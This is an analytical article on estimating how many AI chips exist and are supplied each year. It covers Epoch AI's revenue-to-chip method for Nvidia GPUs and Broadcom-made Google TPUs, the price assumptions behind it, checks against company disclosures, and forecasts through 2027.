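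Such an interval is reliable only if the ranges that go into it are. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, its own accelerators. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's evidence came from two large data centers that Amazon had built for Anthropic, which together held about a million Trainium2 chips. To estimate Amazon's total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were at those sites (70–85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60–90%). A simulation with these ranges gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3–2.7 million. The disclosed number is near the bottom of that interval. Multiplying the midpoints of the two ranges gives about 58% as the share of all Trainium2 chips at the two sites. If Epoch AI counted the chips there correctly, the true share was about 74%.

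Errors can also cancel out, which makes them hard to notice. Epoch AI found that a bug had made its Nvidia model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. The adjustment was reasonable, but the match with Nvidia's total is no longer independent evidence that the prices are right.

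### All the world's GPUs and TPUs in 2023

Several people made such estimates before better data existed, and these can be checked against later figures. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made the broadest one in *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). It estimated this capacity at 3.98 × 10²¹ operations per second, with a range of 1.41 × 10²¹ to 7.77 × 10²¹.

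AI Impacts multiplied consulting firms' estimates of worldwide GPU sales in each year by the computing power a dollar bought that year. It then subtracted the chips that had probably failed, assuming a GPU lasts six years on average, and added up the years. GPUs made up more than 99% of the total.

The TPU estimate started from Google's statement that one data center in Oklahoma had 9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It assumed that the seven sites where Google appeared to rent out TPUs had equal numbers of chips, though some had older models. This gave 2.93 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, equivalent to about 107,000 TPU v4s, the newest model at the time. The true figure was probably much higher, because Google used many TPUs for its own products, and by 2024 it was receiving about two million a year.

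Nvidia's accounts imply a very different estimate of AI chips' share of the total. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, Nvidia had $11.3 billion of AI computing revenue. Epoch AI puts the price of an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip that year, at $10,000–15,000, so that revenue was enough to buy roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million of them. AI Impacts counted GPUs by their speed with 32-bit numbers, which for an A100 is 19.5 teraFLOPS. Together, the year's A100s could therefore perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 0.5% of AI Impacts' total. Including older AI chips would raise that share, but it would remain small.

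This doesn't make the AI Impacts figure wrong, because it also counts gaming cards and probably the graphics processors built into Apple's devices. But using it as a figure for AI would be misleading. Dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed gives two million H100e, which sounds plausible for early 2023 but mixes 32-bit and 8-bit operations. Measured in 8-bit operations, a year's worth of A100s was only about 300,000 H100e.

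AI Impacts checked its result against PaLM, a large language model that Google had trained over 64 days. PaLM would have used about 0.01% of the world's capacity during that time, which AI Impacts thought plausible. This check can catch only very large errors, because a world total ten times smaller would have made the share 0.1%, which sounds just as plausible.

### A ceiling of $75 billion

In 2023 Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* instead set a probable upper limit of $75 billion on the value of all the AI hardware in the world, with older chips valued at what the same computing power would cost in H100s. It based this limit on Nvidia's data center revenue, then about $15 billion a year, and its average revenue growth of 21.3% a year since 2012.

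A reader asked where the $75 billion came from. Dividing $15 billion by 21.3% gives about $70 billion. If sales have always grown at a constant rate, dividing this year's sales by that rate gives the total of all earlier years. The reader thought the division made no sense, but was right that the estimate has to account for Nvidia's market share. The division also ignores that older chips did less work per dollar.

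The author replied with a fuller calculation, which started from Nvidia's latest quarterly data center revenue of $4.28 billion and went back ten years. For each quarter further back, the author reduced revenue by about 5% and computing power per dollar by about 7%. The sum was $56 billion. Dividing it by Nvidia's market share of about 80% gave $70 billion, just under the ceiling.

That sum was too high. A reader who repeated the calculation got $35 billion, and the author agreed that the first result was probably a mistake. The corrected total is $44 billion after adjusting for market share. The reader's version, which started in 2016 and assumed faster growth, came to about $50 billion. The ceiling was loose enough that the mistake didn't matter.

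Later figures support it too. Epoch AI has since estimated that an H100 sold for about $30,700 on average in 2023. At that price, $75 billion would have bought 2.4 million H100s, with about eight times the computing power of the A100s that Nvidia's fiscal 2023 revenue would have bought. That margin is large enough to allow for older chips and for those sold in early 2023.

The growth rate would have produced a forecast that was far too low. At 21.3% a year, Nvidia's data center revenue would have risen from $15 billion in fiscal 2023 to $22 billion in fiscal 2025, but it reached $115 billion, more than five times as much. Although a growth rate that is too low makes forecasts too low, it makes an upper limit on past sales safer because it overestimates those sales.

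### A count by company

In late 2024 an independent writer tried to estimate how much computing power each large AI company had. The estimate started from Nvidia's data center revenue for 2024, about $110 billion. Dividing this by $25,000 per H100-equivalent gave roughly four million H100-equivalents, and dividing by $20,000 gave an upper limit of about five million.

Epoch AI has since estimated that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. Nvidia also sold about a million H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and $11 billion of Blackwell GPUs, which would be about 300,000 chips. The total of four million chips matches the writer's figure, but it is only about 3.5 million H100e, because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed. An error of 15% is very good for this method, though it was partly luck. Including networking revenue made the estimate too high, while the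 H20's low price meant Nvidia sold more chips per dollar than the calculation assumed.

The count was less accurate in dividing the chips among companies. It started from Meta's announced goal of 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, which Meta never confirmed reaching. It then put Microsoft 25–50% higher, partly because Bloomberg data attributed 15% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft and 13% to Meta. Epoch AI, using later Bloomberg figures and a count by the research firm Omdia, puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue through 2024 at 21% and Meta's at 11%, so Microsoft was buying almost twice as much from Nvidia as Meta was. Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers, so even the better figures are analysts' estimates.

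The estimate for Google is based on the assumption that it spent twice as much on TPUs as on GPUs and got the same computing power per dollar from both. This gives 1–1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024. The 2025 estimate uses 400,000 Blackwell GPUs at 2.2 H100e each, or 880,000 H100e. If these made up a third of Google's new capacity, Google added about 2.6 million H100e, for a total of 3.6–4.1 million by the end of 2025.

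Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives about five million for that date, of which almost four million are TPUs. The projection was 20–30% too low, mainly because TPUs were much cheaper for their speed than GPUs. A TPU v6e cost Google about $4,400 per H100e by Epoch AI's prices, compared with more than $25,000 for an H100, though neither price includes a full server.

The projection for Nvidia's 2025 sales had the opposite problem. It forecast $173 billion of revenue and 6.5–7 million GPUs, including five million Blackwells. Nvidia took in $131 billion in the first three quarters, so the revenue forecast was, if anything, too low. But Nvidia had shipped only three million Blackwells by October. The forecast implied an average price of about $26,000 per GPU, while Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells sold for at least $33,000.

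The writer noted that an earlier count by Epoch AI mostly agreed with these figures for 2024. But Epoch AI had also relied on Nvidia's filings, Bloomberg's data and reports on TPU production, so the two estimates would tend to agree even if that evidence were wrong.

### Absurd claims and growth rates

Round numbers are most useful for catching claims that can't be right. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for a data center in Texas. That is $100,000 per chip, but GB200 racks cost less than $50,000 per GPU, even with networking. The two reported figures are therefore inconsistent, though this calculation doesn't show which one is wrong. Epoch AI concludes that the $40 billion may include a later expansion or equipment other than computers.

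The method can also be accurate when a company has a simple business and publishes good data. The GPU rental company CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimated how many it added in 2025 from the electric power of its data centers, then assumed that 80% of the capacity was in use and that H100s rented for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3. This gave an estimate of $4.9 billion in revenue for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Alphabet is much harder to estimate because it has dozens of businesses and two main kinds of accelerator.

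Growth rates are much harder to estimate because they compare two uncertain figures. If each year's figure is uncertain by an independent factor of 2, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, so a true doubling could look like anything from a 25% fall to a fivefold increase.

Using the same method for both years gives the right growth rate only if the method is off by the same factor in each. For 2025, Alphabet's capex of $91 billion, a server share of 60% and an average TPU price of about $6,250 give 8.7 million TPUs, but Google received about two million. For 2026, the same method gives 10 million, against a forecast of about four million. The estimate is 4.4 times too high for 2025 and 2.5 times too high for 2026, so the method gives growth of 14% in a period when TPU production roughly doubled.

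## How many GPUs does Nvidia supply each year?

Nvidia supplied about four million data center GPUs in its fiscal 2025, which nearly matches calendar 2024, and almost five million in fiscal 2026. It is on course for about seven million in fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. Nvidia doesn't publish yearly counts, so these figures come from dividing its revenue by estimated prices. This method can be checked against one public statement by Nvidia. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is more confident in its Nvidia estimates than in those for any other chip designer.

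### From revenue to chips

Nvidia has long divided its data center revenue into compute (mostly GPUs and the servers built around them) and networking (the equipment that connects them). Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from compute revenue alone, which was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Including networking would have raised both the 2025 revenue figure and the chip estimate by 13%.

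Some of the compute revenue comes from software and cloud rental, about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95–99% of compute revenue. Nvidia's cloud business mostly uses chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back, so excluding the rental income does not leave out any chips.

The next step is to split the revenue by chip. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives often mention how much revenue particular chips bring in when they present results. For example, Blackwell GPUs brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue the following quarter. Epoch AI groups similar chips together, such as the H200 with the H100. It counts some minor products as zero, including the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU.

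Finally, Epoch AI divides each chip's revenue by a range of prices. For fiscal 2025, subtracting 3% for software and cloud leaves $99 billion. About $13 billion of that came from the H20, the weaker chip for China, and $11 billion from Blackwell. The rest came from the H100 and H200, which belong to the Hopper generation. With the middle of each price range, the calculation is:

- H100 and H200: $75 billion ÷ $28,200 = 2.7 million
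- H20: $13 billion ÷ $12,200 = 1.1 million
- Blackwell: $11 billion ÷ $37,000 = 0.3 million

The total for that year is about four million GPUs. Epoch AI runs its Monte Carlo simulation on the price ranges to get an interval around this estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of the H100 and H200. The same revenue corresponds to three million of these GPUs at $25,000 each, but only 2.3 million at $32,000.

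### What a Hopper GPU costs

Reported prices for the H100 run from $20,000 to $40,000. In March 2024 CNBC wrote that analysts estimated the price at $25,000–40,000, but didn't say whether this covered only the GPU or also part of a server. Six months later the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia had cut the price to $20,000–23,000.

The best evidence comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In late 2025 he said Nvidia had sold four million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, which is $25,000 each. But the unit and revenue totals both look heavily rounded.

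The H200 probably kept the average price up as the H100 became cheaper. It has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, which adds about $1,000 to its manufacturing cost. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so manufacturing costs are about a quarter of the price. At that margin, the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the H200's price. At least one analyst expected most Hopper sales to be H200s from the second half of 2024.

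Epoch AI's ranges for the H100 and H200 together are $27,000–35,000 in 2023, $25,000–32,000 in 2024 and $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

### Why a rack's price is too high

Customers often buy GPUs inside servers, and server prices are easier to find. In 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that a server with eight H100s cost about $270,000, or $34,000 per GPU. The GPUs accounted for $195,000 of that, or $24,000 each. Nvidia receives only part of what customers pay for servers.

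Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers that contain Nvidia GPUs. According to one 2023 report, complete servers from Nvidia made up about 20% of its data center revenue. If parts other than GPUs account for 28% of a server's price, they would be only about 6% of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs for racks of 72. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. Part of that price is for networking equipment, which Nvidia records as networking revenue. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that Epoch AI examined. Subtracting that share leaves $36,000–40,000 per GPU.

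Other evidence suggests somewhat lower prices. Huang said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000–40,000. Epoch AI estimates that the chip costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000–32,000 at a margin of 75–80%. The bank HSBC estimated the price of a GB200 rack at $2.6 million. Epoch AI uses $33,000–42,000 for a GPU in a GB200 rack, a range it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

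It adds 10–20% for the B300, mostly because the chip has about 100 gigabytes more memory. Apple reportedly paid $3.7–4 million per GB300 rack, or $51,000–55,000 per GPU. But Apple buys far fewer AI chips than a hyperscaler, and that price also includes the rest of the rack.

### Testing the method

Huang's statement in late 2025 also covered Blackwell, putting shipments by October 2025, excluding China, at four million Hoppers and three million Blackwells. His slide listed the Blackwells as six million because it counted the two dies in each one separately. For the same chips and period, Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The total of 6.84 million is within 3% of Huang's seven million, but the model is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

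The Hopper result is the weaker test, because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's figures. Its estimates also imply Hopper revenue of about $126 billion, well above Huang's $100 billion. L40 sales might account for some of the difference, since Epoch AI's method counts them as Hopper revenue. But one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion for the L40 in 2023, so those sales are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Huang may have rounded down.

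Several things could explain the shortfall in Blackwells:

- **Rounding.** Any number of dies above 5.5 million rounds to six million, so the true count could be as low as 2.75 million GPUs. That would remove about half of the gap. It can't remove all of it, because 2.54 million GPUs have 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to five million.
- **The split between generations.** The model has 300,000 more Hoppers than Huang reported. At $28,000 each, they account for about $8 billion. If that money really came from Blackwell, it would add about 200,000 Blackwells.
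- **Cheaper versions.** Epoch AI prices all Blackwells as if they were in racks. GPUs sold for eight-GPU servers cost slightly less, and the B100 less still.
- **Prices.** Epoch AI's estimates for Blackwell may be too high in general.

Later revenue figures provide a check on the Blackwell price. Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the first quarter of large-scale sales and about $24 billion in the next. It then grew by 17% (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts $46 billion revenue in another record quarter*) to about $28 billion. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, total compute revenue was $43.0 billion (Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*). About $2 billion of that came from Hopper, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, leaving about $41 billion for Blackwell.

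The four quarters add up to $104 billion. Dividing by three million gives about $35,000 per GPU, or $38,000 if the true number was 2.75 million. The middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, weighted by its split between B200s and B300s, is about $39,000. Epoch AI's prices are therefore probably too high, by up to about 10%, and its Blackwell counts too low by a similar amount.

### The count through 2026

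Nvidia's revenue has roughly doubled since Huang's statement. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. But newer results are harder to convert into chip counts, because in May 2026 Nvidia began breaking down this revenue by type of customer instead of by compute and networking.

For the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia still reported the old revenue split alongside the new one, with $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. Compute revenue had grown by 18% from the previous quarter, so it must have been about $51 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026. Adding the first three quarters gives $162 billion in compute revenue for the year.

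For the next quarter, Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports data center revenue of $89 billion and 18% growth in networking. That puts networking at about $17.5 billion and compute at $71.5 billion. If networking has stayed at about a fifth of data center revenue, compute was $86 billion in the quarter to October.

Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, plus or minus 3%, which would mean about $97 billion for compute. That quarter has an extra week, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, so total revenue would rise by 12% but revenue per week by only about 4%. For all of fiscal 2027, compute revenue comes to about $315 billion.

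Rubin shipments are also difficult to estimate. Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August, and it brought in $20 billion by the end of October, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia disclosed neither the number shipped nor an average price per system, as Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

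Two statements from Nvidia's August call suggest a rough price per GPU. Nvidia said a gigawatt of data center capacity could bring it $40 billion of revenue with Rubin, up from $25 billion with Blackwell. It also said a planned 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the site would bring Nvidia $170 billion, or about $113,000 per GPU. Subtracting a fifth for networking leaves about $90,000.

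That is probably too high, because the $40 billion also includes ordinary processors and a separate inference chip. Raising the B300's price of $43,000 by 60%, the same as the increase in revenue per gigawatt, gives $69,000. This assumes both GPUs need the same amount of power, and the result still includes the extra products. A range of $60,000–90,000 seems reasonable, with a central estimate of about $73,000. If four-fifths of the $20 billion was for compute, Nvidia shipped 180,000–270,000 Rubin GPUs by the end of October.

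| Nvidia fiscal year (closest calendar year) | Compute revenue, billions of dollars | GPUs, millions | H100e, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (2022) | 11.3 | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) |
| 2024 (2023) | 38.9 | 1.4 (1.2–2.0) | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) |
| 2025 (2024) | 102.3 | 4.0 (3.5–4.6) | 3.5 (3.1–4.0) |
| 2026 (2025) | 162 | 4.8 (4.0–5.4) | 10 (8.5–11.5) |
| 2027 (2026), partly forecast | 315 | 7 (5.5–8) | 22 (17–27) |

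The table includes chips made for China. It applies Epoch AI's method to Nvidia's fiscal years. The ranges come mainly from low and high prices, so they are not Epoch AI's published intervals. The fiscal 2024 estimate assumes that a tenth of the revenue came from the A100 and its Chinese version, which were then being phased out.

The fiscal 2026 count starts with Huang's figure of three million Blackwells and subtracts the 300,000 sold before the year began. It then adds 1.2 million for the last quarter, 500,000 H100s and H200s, and 400,000 H20s.

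The estimate for fiscal 2027 is the least certain. It attributes 5% of compute revenue to software, cloud and processors sold without GPUs. It also assumes that a Blackwell sells for $40,000 and that Rubin makes up 40% of compute revenue in the final quarter. This gives about six million Blackwells and 750,000 Rubins. The Rubins would be 11% of the chips but 30% of the H100e.

From fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026, the number of GPUs Nvidia supplied rose by about 20%, while their total compute in H100 equivalents (H100e) nearly tripled. Compute grew faster because Blackwell replaced the H100 and H200, and the slow H20 almost disappeared.

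The new reporting does show more clearly who buys the chips. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, large public clouds and internet companies accounted for about $147 billion of data center revenue, or 54%. Without networking, that would be about $118 billion, or 23% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on capex from January to September. The true share for those four is somewhat lower, because Nvidia's group includes other companies. The rest of Nvidia's sales go mostly to smaller cloud companies, other businesses and governments. Hyperscalers also rent some of that capacity.

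### Orders for Blackwell and Rubin

In October 2025, Huang spoke of $500 billion of cumulative demand for Blackwell and Rubin through 2026, according to S&P Global (2025). On its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, Nvidia said it had full confidence in $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through calendar 2027.

Both figures now look low. If they include networking, Nvidia will have sold about $570 billion of Blackwell and Rubin products by January 2027, 14% more than the $500 billion figure. It would then need to sell only about $430 billion in the following year to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

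Nvidia expects much more than that. In August it forecast total revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which nearly matches calendar 2027. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia raised this to about 75% in November, on its first earnings call since Huang's resignation. Growth of 75% would bring revenue to about $740 billion, including roughly $690 billion from data centers at their current share. The earlier totals are best read as the demand that Nvidia could already see, so they are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

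Nvidia says that supply, not demand, sets the 75% figure. In August its customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double. Nvidia has also contracted for more parts, raising its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At the gross margin of 72–73% that Nvidia expects, $390 billion of parts would go into about $1.4 trillion of products, nearly two years of sales at the fiscal 2028 rate. But some of the agreements run to the end of the decade, so the commitments don't show how many GPUs Nvidia will deliver in any one year.

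Revenue will also grow faster than the number of chips in fiscal 2028. During 2026 Nvidia absorbed much of the increase in memory prices, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 75% in July to 71–72% in the quarter to January. Price increases take effect from February 2027, and the shift to Rubin will raise the average price further.

A few statements give GPU numbers directly. In May Nvidia said Amazon's cloud business would add more than a million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, starting in 2026. In August it announced two million more, to be deployed by July 2028. If deployment is spread evenly, the second order comes to a million GPUs a year, about a seventh of Nvidia's estimated supply for fiscal 2027.

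Google's cloud service for Rubin can support up to 960,000 GPUs across several sites. That figure is the size of the largest system a customer could use rather than an order, and Google has not said it will buy that many.

### Does Fubon count the same thing?

Fubon's estimates of 8.2 million data center GPUs in 2026 and 12.4 million in 2028 are higher than the revenue method suggests. Tom's Hardware, which reported the estimates, does not say what Fubon counts as a GPU, but Fubon must be counting packages rather than dies. If it were counting dies, 8.2 million would mean 4.1 million GPUs with two dies each, and Nvidia's compute hardware revenue of about $300 billion would come to $73,000 per GPU. That is far too much for a year in which most of the chips were Blackwells.

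Counted that way, Nvidia would be earning about $37,000 per GPU. If Rubin GPUs cost about $73,000, the Blackwells would have to average $33,000, slightly less than in 2025, even though more of them are now B300s, which cost more. That average is possible but seems a little low. Fubon may be including cheaper data center GPUs that Epoch AI leaves out, or chips that Nvidia's suppliers had made but Nvidia had not yet sold. Nvidia's inventory had grown to $32 billion by July as the company prepared to launch Rubin. Seven million and 8.2 million are close enough that either could be right, and the difference isn't evidence that Epoch AI has missed a separate group of chips.

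The 2028 figure is harder to check. It implies that the number of GPUs will grow by 51% in two years, or 23% a year, while Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% in the first of those years. Both forecasts can be right, because Rubin costs much more. If compute revenue reached $550 billion in fiscal 2028 and nearly all of it came from Rubin at $73,000, Nvidia would sell only about seven million GPUs, no more than the year before. Reaching Fubon's 12.4 million would then require a large increase in 2028 or much cheaper chips. Even if the number of GPUs didn't grow, their computing power in 8-bit operations would grow severalfold.

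### Chips for China

American export rules affect the number of chips Nvidia supplies far more than their total computing power. Nvidia responded to the first restrictions with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that met the rules. The A800 and H800 made up about a fifth of its sales until the United States banned them in October 2023. The H20 followed in February 2024. In fiscal 2025, it made up about a quarter of Nvidia's GPUs and 13% of its compute revenue, but less than 5% of the computing power it supplied, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

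Huang's total of seven million therefore leaves out many chips. By October 2025 Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s. Adding them would raise his total to 8.5 million GPUs but increase its computing power by only about 2%. Each H800 would add more computing power, because the H800 was much faster than the H20.

The United States stopped H20 exports in April 2025. H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month and fell by $4.0 billion in the next. Total compute revenue fell by 1% as a result. The government later granted some licenses, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them by late August (Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)). H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million.

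The government has since licensed the more powerful H200 for China. Nvidia had earned nothing from those licenses by May 2026, and in the quarter to July sales under them were less than 1% of data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At $25,000 each, that is at most about 35,000 GPUs. Nvidia's forecasts include no compute revenue from data centers in China.

If the Chinese market reopened, the total number of GPUs Nvidia supplies would probably not rise much at first. Huang has estimated that market at about $50 billion a year, equal to 16% of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2027. But Nvidia expects supply to remain short until at least January 2028, so most of the memory and factory capacity for additional Chinese orders would have to be diverted from chips it could sell elsewhere.

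## How many TPUs does Google obtain each year?

Google received about two million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. Broadcom and MediaTek will probably make about three million in 2026, of which Google will receive roughly 2.6 million and Anthropic most of the rest. These figures are less certain than those for Nvidia, because Google has not published a total to check them against.

### Google's share of Broadcom's revenue

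Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts its TPU estimates from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. XPUs brought in $8–8.5 billion of that, and networking the rest. Broadcom's two main XPU customers that year were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

In fiscal 2025 Broadcom had $20 billion of AI revenue, of which XPUs made up about $13 billion. Epoch AI puts Google's part at $12–13 billion, on three kinds of evidence:

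- Alphabet's capex grew by about 75%. If its spending on TPUs grew equally fast, it reached $12–13 billion.
- Some analysts attribute about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue in 2025 to Google, which gives roughly $12 billion.
- Other analysts estimate Google's spending directly, at $11–13 billion.

The top of that range is probably too high, because $13 billion would be all of Broadcom's XPU revenue and leave nothing for Meta. The capex argument also assumes that TPUs took the same share of Alphabet's capex in both years, and that share can change quickly. Still, the plausible range for 2025 spending is narrow, while the price of a TPU is much less certain.

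### What Google pays for a TPU

Epoch AI calculates the manufacturing cost of each TPU generation by adding four components. The first is the processor die, whose cost it estimates from the die's size, the price of a silicon wafer and the share of dies that work. The others are memory, advanced packaging, and a combined category for the circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing.

Epoch AI converts this cost to a price using a gross margin for Broadcom of about 60%, with a range of 50–65%. At 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ 0.4 = $2,500.

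The evidence on Broadcom's TPU margin is indirect. In early 2024 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, which were then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said margins on its custom AI chips, which it calls XPUs, were lower than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was 45–50% and said margins on AI chips would be fairly consistent with those on Broadcom's other chips, which suggests 60–65%. The difference matters most for expensive chips. A TPU v7 that costs $5,050 to make would sell for $10,100 at a 50% margin and $14,400 at 65%.

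| TPU | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 | 0.07 | $33,000 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | 0.14 | $24,000 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 | $14,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
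| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |

The costs and prices come from Epoch AI. The H100e values are based on Google's 8-bit specifications, except the v4i's, which is based on Epoch AI's sales database. The last column is the median price divided by the H100e value.

Other estimates mostly agree with these prices. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. But it put the v7 at $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. If the v7's price is $8,000, the same spending buys 50% more of them than at $12,000.

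### How the product mix changes the result

Google buys several kinds of TPU at once, at very different prices. For $12 billion, it could buy 2.9 million v6e chips at $4,100 each or one million v7 chips at $12,000 each. The v6e chips would provide 2.7 million H100e and the v7 chips 2.3 million. Buying v6e chips would therefore give Google almost three times as many chips but only about 17% more computing power.

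Google therefore bought only about a tenth more TPUs in 2025 than in 2024, although it spent around 70% more and the total computing power of the chips it bought quadrupled. In 2024 it mainly bought the v5e and v5p. If two-thirds were v5e, the average price was $3,800, and $7.25 billion bought 1.9 million chips totaling 0.55 million H100e. In 2025 the v6e dominated, the v5p stayed in production, and the v7 followed late in the year. If the mix was 60% v6e, 20% v5p and 20% v7, the average price was about $6,100, and $12.5 billion bought 2.1 million chips totaling 2.3 million H100e.

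These two illustrative mixes add up to 2.9 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google had almost four million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025. Part of the difference comes from chips made before fiscal 2024 or in the last two months of calendar 2025, after Broadcom's fiscal year ended. The real mix may also have included more of the newest chips.

Epoch AI has little public information about the mix of TPU models and relies heavily on conversations with experts. The experts said that TPU production tends to switch quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia makes old and new GPUs side by side for several quarters. Training chips such as the v5p and inference chips such as the v6e are made in parallel, but mostly only one model of each type is in production at a time. Production usually starts before or around the time Google offers cloud customers a preview of the chip. The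 v5e, for example, was in volume production several months before its preview in August 2023.

In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its model to include these faster transitions. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the change raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but their estimated number by only about 5% and their estimated total cost by about 3%. The new model phases out the v5e by the end of 2024 and makes the v6e dominant from early 2025. A v6e costs 50% more than a v5e, so the same money buys a third fewer chips but about three times the computing power.

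The loss of chips doesn't show up in the total because Epoch AI also lowered its estimates of Broadcom's margin. It cut the range for fiscal 2023 from 65–75% to 55–70%, and the upper end for later years from 70% to 65%. Lower margins mean lower prices, so the same money buys more chips. After both changes, the average TPU in the model was 29% faster and about 2% cheaper than before.

The 36% revision is a reason for caution about older TPU estimates in H100e, because neither Broadcom's revenue nor anyone's count of chips had changed. Errors of this kind should be smaller for 2026, because the v6e and v7 cost Google similar amounts per H100e, while the v5e cost about three times as much.

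### Broadcom's results in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates, in an entry dated November 4, 2026, that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, or two million H100e, in the third quarter. That is 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than a v7 provides. Rounding could explain the difference, since 830,000 chips with 1.95 million H100e would average 2.35. A few of the chips may also have been from the next generation. The previous quarter's average was about 2.1 H100e, so perhaps a fifth of the chips shipped then were still v6e.

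Broadcom's accounts are consistent with this estimate. In the fiscal quarter that ended on August 2, its AI revenue was $16.7 billion, and custom chips (XPUs) made up 73% of that, or $12.2 billion, according to the investment site TIKR. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, or 79% of the XPU revenue. This is close to the share that the bank HSBC had forecast for 2026, when it expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue.

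This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI's usual method starts from the same Broadcom revenue. If a v7 cost $8,000, the same $9.6 billion would have bought 1.2 million, and the accounts would fit equally well. Epoch AI's quarter may also not match Broadcom's. If Epoch AI's figure covers July to September, about two-thirds of it falls in Broadcom's next fiscal quarter, when revenue was higher. The average price would then be about $14,000, which is possible after the rise in memory prices.

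TIKR also says that XPU shipments rose more than 3.5 times in a year. This matches the growth in XPU revenue, but it can't refer to the number of TPUs. A year earlier, Broadcom had about $5.2 billion of quarterly AI revenue and said XPUs were 65% of that, or $3.4 billion, so XPU revenue rose 3.6 times. If Google accounted for 90% of the $3.4 billion and paid $6,100 per chip, it bought about 500,000 TPUs in that quarter. The number of TPUs would then have risen by only about 60%.

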